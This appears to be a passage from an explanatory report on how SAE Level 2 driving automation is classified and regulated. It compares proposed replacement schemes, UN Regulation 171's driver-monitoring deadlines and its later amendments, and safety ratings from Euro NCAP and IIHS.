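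Headlights matter because carmakers often sell partial automation on more expensive versions of a model, which may also have better lights. A comparison that ignores this would attribute the headlights' safety benefit to the automation. In 2024, the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization of IIHS that analyses insurance claims, similarly found little sign that partial automation reduced claims beyond the effect of crash-avoidance features.

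These studies count all of a car's crashes, whether or not the Level 2 feature was on, so drivers cannot distort the result by choosing when to use it. The crash rates also reflect crashes that were avoided because the car held its lane or the driver corrected it in time, while NTSB's investigations do not.

This approach dilutes any effect. Suppose a tenth of a car's crashes happen in the kind of driving for which its owner uses the feature. If the feature doubled the crash rate there, the car's total would rise by only 10%, and a study would need roughly 1,700 crashes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. If it halved the rate, the total would fall by 5%, and the study would need roughly 6,000 crashes in each group.

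Finding no benefit is therefore strong evidence that basic Level 2 features do not prevent a large share of all crashes. It is weaker evidence about their effect while they are on, because the studies could have missed a moderate harm or benefit. Neither study reported a clear overall increase in crashes, so they also do not prove that supervision fails dangerously often.

The studies also cannot separate the two parts of the crash formula, the system's failures and the driver's failures to correct them. To do that, researchers would need to count the critical failures that drivers corrected, which neither police nor insurers record.

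The cars in these studies also had older technology. The Nissans and BMWs were from 2019 or earlier and had basic lane-following features. A door-to-door feature might be easier to study this way, because if an owner used it on most trips, driving without it would dilute its effect much less. But Tesla sells its feature as software for cars that otherwise have the same equipment, so an insurer would need to know which owners had bought it and when they used it.

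## Proposed replacements and the rules added to the label

Critics of the SAE levels have proposed several replacements, while regulators and rating bodies have mostly left the levels alone and added requirements for the cars they cover. The basic and door-to-door features, which share a label under J3016, are a good test of both approaches. A scheme that met the critics' complaints would put the two features in different categories and specify how closely drivers must watch and how the car ensures that they do. It would also allow someone outside the company to check the category.

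### Sorting cars by what the driver is responsible for

*A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) describes four modes for ordinary use. In *assistive* mode, a person drives and the car helps. In *supervised* mode, the car drives, while a person watches the road and is responsible for safety. In *automated* mode, the car is responsible for the driving, and somebody on board looks after everything else, such as buckling up the children. In *autonomous* mode, the car needs nobody to do any of these tasks. Koopman adds a fifth mode, *road testing*, in which a trained safety driver supervises unfinished technology.

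The basic feature belongs in supervised mode, which requires an effective driver monitoring system. Koopman argues that an ordinary driver can't reasonably supervise a car able to turn at junctions, so the door-to-door feature probably counts as road testing. In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), Koopman proposed using the same distinction in regulation. Features like cruise control would stay under conventional rules, and test platforms would have to follow SAE J3018, a standard for road-testing safety.

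The modes also differ in who is liable. A supervising driver is responsible for safety unless the car does something dangerous that a reasonable driver could not have corrected. In road testing, the organization running the test is responsible, and it has to select, train and monitor its drivers.

For door-to-door features, this scheme is more of a verdict than a description. A person who buys such a car has no training as a safety driver and no testing organization supporting them, and they learn little from the category except that they should not be supervising the feature. The verdict also depends on a judgment about what ordinary people can supervise, so the same feature would have to change category if the evidence changed.

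The boundaries between the modes are not sharp. Koopman maps assistive mode to Level 1 and "some portions" of Level 2, so a lane-centring system designed for the driver to steer along with it might fit either assistive or supervised mode. Supervised mode also includes Level 3 because, on Koopman's reading of J3016, the user is expected to take over without notice in some cases. Under J3016, a Level 3 user is expected to respond to certain failures elsewhere in the vehicle but may stop watching the road, which supervised mode does not allow. The scheme therefore loses the "very bright line" that SAE's committee wanted between Levels 2 and 3. Koopman concedes that the scheme has shades of grey and offers it for public discussion rather than for engineering.

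### Drawing a line at the junction

Koopman's later proposal, *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, keeps the levels but divides Level 2. A feature that follows a single road is Level 2, even if it changes lanes. If it can also move from one road to another, by turning at a junction or taking a ramp, it is Level 2+. Legislators would apply the same rules to Level 2+ as to Level 3, because Koopman expects both to make drivers complacent and slow to react.

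This definition is the easiest to check. An inspector can enter a destination and see whether the car turns. The company's intentions make no difference, so the definition would close the Level 2 loophole for features that turn. Koopman expects some disputes over borderline cases, probably about what counts as a separate roadway.

The objection is to where Level 2+ begins. The category includes both a motorway feature that takes exit ramps and a feature that turns left across city traffic. Koopman confirms that Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, a motorway feature, would be Level 2+. A lane-centring feature that almost never errs stays in the lower category, although Nordhoff and colleagues found that the Tesla owners they interviewed relaxed more with Autopilot than with the door-to-door feature.

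Koopman can answer that junctions are harder to supervise even for someone who is watching. In an example from 2022, a car waiting to turn left suddenly pulls out in front of oncoming traffic. A person driving the car would not have pressed the accelerator, but a supervising driver learns of the mistake only once the car has started to move, and has to brake when it is already heading into the other lane. This is a good reason for stricter rules at junctions, whatever the driver's state of mind.

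The definition doesn't require any safeguards, so it depends on the rules for Level 3 to provide them. Koopman wants the car to keep itself safe until the driver has had time to re-engage, which could take 10 or 30 seconds or longer. A door-to-door feature that could always do this would hardly need a supervisor, so a strict version of the rule might effectively ban supervised door-to-door features.

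### Fewer categories

Other reformers would reduce the number of categories. Kim and colleagues summarize three modes that BASt, the German institute whose scheme SAE adapted, has since published to explain automation to the public. In *assisted* driving, the driver keeps full responsibility. In *automated* driving, the car takes over that responsibility, but the driver must resume driving when asked. In *autonomous* driving, the car needs no driver. BASt based these modes on those used by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

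Seppelt and colleagues go further and suggest two categories, "driving" and "riding", so that people know who is responsible for safety and whether they are free to do other things.

Both schemes group the basic and door-to-door features under one label, "assisted" or "driving", and also merge Level 1 with Level 2. They therefore show less than the SAE levels do about how hard a car is to supervise, but they make clear whether the driver has to watch the road. Many Super Cruise users told IIHS that texting was safe with the system on. Being told "you are driving" might help them more than a finer classification would, though Seppelt and colleagues did not test this.

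Two categories also fit Level 3 poorly. A person reading in a traffic jam is riding, but has to be ready to drive when the car signals. BASt's middle category covers this person, but drivers could easily confuse its name, "automated", with "autonomous".

An outsider could check either scheme by reading what the maker tells its customers about who is responsible. That is easier than establishing design intent from internal plans, but the maker still chooses what to tell them.

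### Describing the car and the driver separately

Kim and colleagues recommend describing what the system can do, and where, separately from what the person has to do. Specialists would use a detailed description with several dimensions, and the public would see a few broad modes, such as manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. They compare this to biology, where most people only need to know that an animal is a small cat, while a specialist needs to know the species.

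This describes the two example features well. They differ in capability, since one follows a road and the other also handles junctions, but the human role in both is to supervise throughout. The public modes are less clear, because Kim and colleagues do not specify where assisted driving ends. A door-to-door feature sounds like supervised automation, but the feature that only follows a road could be either assisted driving or supervised automation.

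SAE could reply that J3016 already asks people to state a feature's operational design domain along with its level. Kim and colleagues would make that information part of the classification itself, so that it would be harder for a salesperson to leave out. They don't claim to have solved the problem, and they note that other schemes have also caused confusion, including a ten-level scale by Sheridan that some researchers wanted to adapt for cars.

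| Scheme | Basic feature | Door-to-door feature | Attention required, and how it is secured | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE levels | Level 2 | Level 2 | Driver supervises; no safeguard required | Little, because the level rests on design intent |
| Koopman's modes | Supervised | Probably road testing | Eyes on the road, with effective monitoring; trained driver for road testing | Whether the car turns at junctions |
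| Koopman's Level 2+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ | Left to the rules for Level 3 | Whether the car turns or takes ramps |
| BASt modes | Assisted | Assisted | Driver fully responsible; no safeguard required | What the maker tells customers |
| "Driving" or "riding" | Driving | Driving | Driver responsible and not free to do other things; no safeguard required | What the maker tells customers |
| Kim and colleagues | Follows one road; driver supervises | Also handles junctions; driver supervises | Role stated separately; no safeguard required | Capabilities by testing, the role only from the maker |

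None of these schemes classifies features by how often they fail. A label that did so would need a reliable way to measure the failure rate and would go out of date with each software update.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires when a driver looks away

The most detailed rules for supervision come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle standards for the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other markets. The United States does not apply UNECE's rules on assisted driving. *UN Regulation No 171*, in force since September 22, 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which it equates with SAE Level 2. Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs a national authority's approval before it can sell a car with such a system.

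In its introduction, UNECE accepts Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants. "The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it, and the less closely the driver will supervise over time. The car must therefore monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and it cannot activate the system unless it can do so.

A driver counts as visually disengaged when their gaze or head is turned away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines these areas but is not allowed to include the dashboard or instrument panel. For speeds above 10 km/h, the original version of the regulation sets the following deadlines for a driver who looks away and does not look back.

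| Time since looking away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road, with a visual signal and usually a sound or vibration too | 167 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more intensely, always with a sound or vibration | 267 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately | 433 metres |
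| 18 seconds | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop | 600 metres |

These are the latest permitted times, and a manufacturer may warn earlier or skip stages. Looking up ends the first two warnings, but the instruction at 13 seconds ends only when the driver takes control. A car that can change lanes by itself or with the driver's confirmation must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway before stopping, where this is possible and safe. After more than one such stop in a trip, the driver must not be able to switch the system on again until they next start the car.

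The rules for hands work similarly. In the original version, the car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds without hands on it, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must escalate the prompt within ten more seconds and begin to stop within another ten.

The older UN Regulation 79, under which hands-on features had been approved, was much more lenient. As ISO describes it, the first visual warning could come after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and the first sound after 30. The system then had up to another 30 seconds to switch off. This could leave an unresponsive driver in a moving car that nobody was steering. The newer regulation avoids this by requiring the car to stop.

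Regulation 171 might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. It sets the same five-second limit on looking away from the road as Ford's system did, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count, so the driver's short looks at the screen might not have triggered a warning.

UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, for example by making the driver look at the road for longer before the count restarts. A strict version of this requirement might have produced an alert in San Antonio. But each manufacturer designs its own method and the authority judges it, so the result could vary from car to car.

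The sequence also does not start if the driver is looking at the obstacle but expects the car to avoid it, as some drivers on the Swedish test track did. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged.

### Junctions, limits and annual reports

Regulation 171 requires much of the information that Kim and colleagues want, although it does not divide Level 2 into named categories. For each approval, the manufacturer fills in a table showing whether the system keeps its lane, changes lanes or performs other manoeuvres, at what speeds, and on which kinds of road. A basic feature would need one row and a door-to-door feature several. The authority can compare these entries with documents and with tests on tracks and public roads, so the description does not depend only on what the manufacturer intends.

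A feature that turns at junctions must also be designed to respond to traffic lights, stop signs, crossing traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Where possible, the driver should get at least three seconds' notice before the car starts a manoeuvre by itself. This would help when the driver has to guess which gap the car will take.

However, UNECE uses the phrase "shall be designed to" for requirements that are difficult to verify from performance, so an authority may judge them from the design instead. For example, UNECE sets no maximum error rate at red lights. It also accepts in the introduction that a system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules, and that the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". This resembles the leftover allocation that Canellas and Haga criticized in J3016.

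The rules on operating limits have similar gaps. The system must aim to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, notify the driver and stop assisting in a controllable way. If it cannot detect a limit, the manufacturer must persuade the authority that this is safe. Ford would have had to justify its 65 mph limit on slowing for stationary vehicles under this rule, though it is unclear how it would have done so.

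Manufacturers must report serious crashes to the authority. At least once a year, they must also report the distance driven with the system active and how often it stopped because the driver did not respond. NTSB spent years asking NHTSA for such mileage data. Manufacturers do not have to report how often drivers corrected the car, so the data cannot be used to distinguish how often the system failed from how often drivers missed a failure.

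The regulation also does not cover every Level 2 car. A lane-centring system approved under Regulation 79 can keep that approval, even if it works alongside adaptive cruise control, unless the manufacturer declares it part of a newer system. European rules therefore already treat many basic features differently from door-to-door ones. The features that can stay under the older, weaker rules need little correction on a motorway, and drivers are likely to relax when using them.

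### Hands off, with more manoeuvres

UNECE has since allowed cars to do more with less driver involvement. The first set of amendments, the 01 series, lets cars start manoeuvres by themselves and omit requests to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). These amendments became binding on September 26, 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, reports in *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) that they allowed both only on motorways. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported in November that BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly anywhere, to have a hands-off system approved under the regulation.

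The 02 series goes further. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) explains that it lets cars start manoeuvres by themselves on all roads, including city streets, if the driver's hands are on the wheel, and on motorways even if they are not. UN delegates adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries had six months to object to the previous amendments before they took effect, so on the same timetable the 02 series would not be binding before the end of 2026.

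ETSC objects that a driver who is looking at the road may not be ready to act, and that Europe has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. At a January 2026 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway welcomed stronger driver monitoring but warned that assisted driving might become too close to automated driving.

At the same meeting, China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. These replies are a weak basis for expanding what cars may do, because no one knows much about how people supervise door-to-door features over months of use.

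The expansion may continue. A draft supplement listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would have let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without prompting the driver to hold the wheel. At the working party's meeting in May, China said the "highway-like" concept did not fit its road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be. Delegates amended the draft and sent it to a vote in November 2026.

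### Ratings, guidance and industry promises

Safety ratings can pressure manufacturers where regulations don't. Since 2020, Euro NCAP has graded assisted driving from "entry" to "very good", partly by weighing how much the car helps against how well it keeps the driver engaged. In the first round, Tesla's Model 3 scored highly for assistance but was graded only "moderate" because it scored poorly on driver engagement. Under this method, a more capable car has to do more to keep its driver involved, which is close to what critics want from the levels.

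IIHS rates only the safeguards. It checks whether the car monitors the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its reminders escalate, what happens if the driver does not respond, and whether the driver can steer without switching the system off. In its first ratings, in March 2024, 11 of 14 systems were poor, two were marginal, one was acceptable and none was good. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were both rated poor. All 14 were driver assistance systems of the kind J3016 places at Level 2, so a buyer could not have learned of these differences from the level alone.

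Both programmes assess how a car responds to an inattentive driver, which testers can observe without knowing the manufacturer's intentions. Neither measures how often the driver will have to correct the car. A high rating is not proof of fewer crashes, since drivers can learn to answer reminders by nudging the wheel rather than watching the road.

ISO's technical specification on Level 2, ISO/TS 5283-1, published in October 2025, divides *driver readiness* into three parts. The driver must be available, which includes being alert and physically able to act, and must be engaged in the remaining work of driving. The driver must also have the *intention to intervene*, meaning that they would decide to act when the car needs correcting. J3016 has no term for this intention, which many of the drivers in the Swedish experiments seem to have lacked. ISO also avoids the term "hands-free" because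 it may suggest that people can use their free hands for something else.

ISO's document contains no technical requirements, so a manufacturer cannot fail it. Its most useful advice is to test what drivers do without monitoring, whether monitoring changes that, and how the whole system performs in realistic difficult situations and in the field. A manufacturer that did all this would know far more about supervision than one that measured only how long its drivers looked away.

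The American industry's voluntary principles date from 2021. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, restated them in May 2023 and urged NHTSA and Congress to revisit them. Under the principles, every car with a Level 2 feature should have escalating warnings and a driver monitoring system that is on whenever the feature is and cannot be disabled. Companies should also choose names that do not exaggerate what a system can do. Bozzella gives "Autopilot" and "full self-driving" as examples of names that do.

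China has chosen a mandatory standard. Its industry ministry's September 2025 draft divides "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2 features, into systems that keep to one lane, those that can also change lanes, and those that follow a navigation route. In January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party that the country was still developing the standard and was following Regulation 171 closely. If the final text keeps these categories, rules in a large car market will distinguish basic from door-to-door features roughly as Koopman wanted, without a change to the SAE levels.

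### What the added rules concede

Regulation 171 cites J3016's description of Level 2 and adds requirements for monitoring the driver's eyes, limiting where the system works, and making a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. These rules are needed because assigning supervision to the driver does not ensure that the driver supervises. The critics are therefore right that the label lacks these safeguards, though as SAE argues, another document can supply them.

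The rules also weaken the case for replacing the levels. An authority can require more from a car that turns at junctions by listing what the car does, as UNECE and the Chinese draft both do, without adding a new level number. Replacing the levels without such requirements would achieve less, because drivers could learn that they were "assisted" or "driving" and still buy a car that never checked whether they were looking at the road.

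This remedy depends on legislators writing the extra rules. In the many American states that have not closed the Level 2 loophole, drivers have to rely on recalls, safety ratings and whatever safeguards the manufacturer chose to include.
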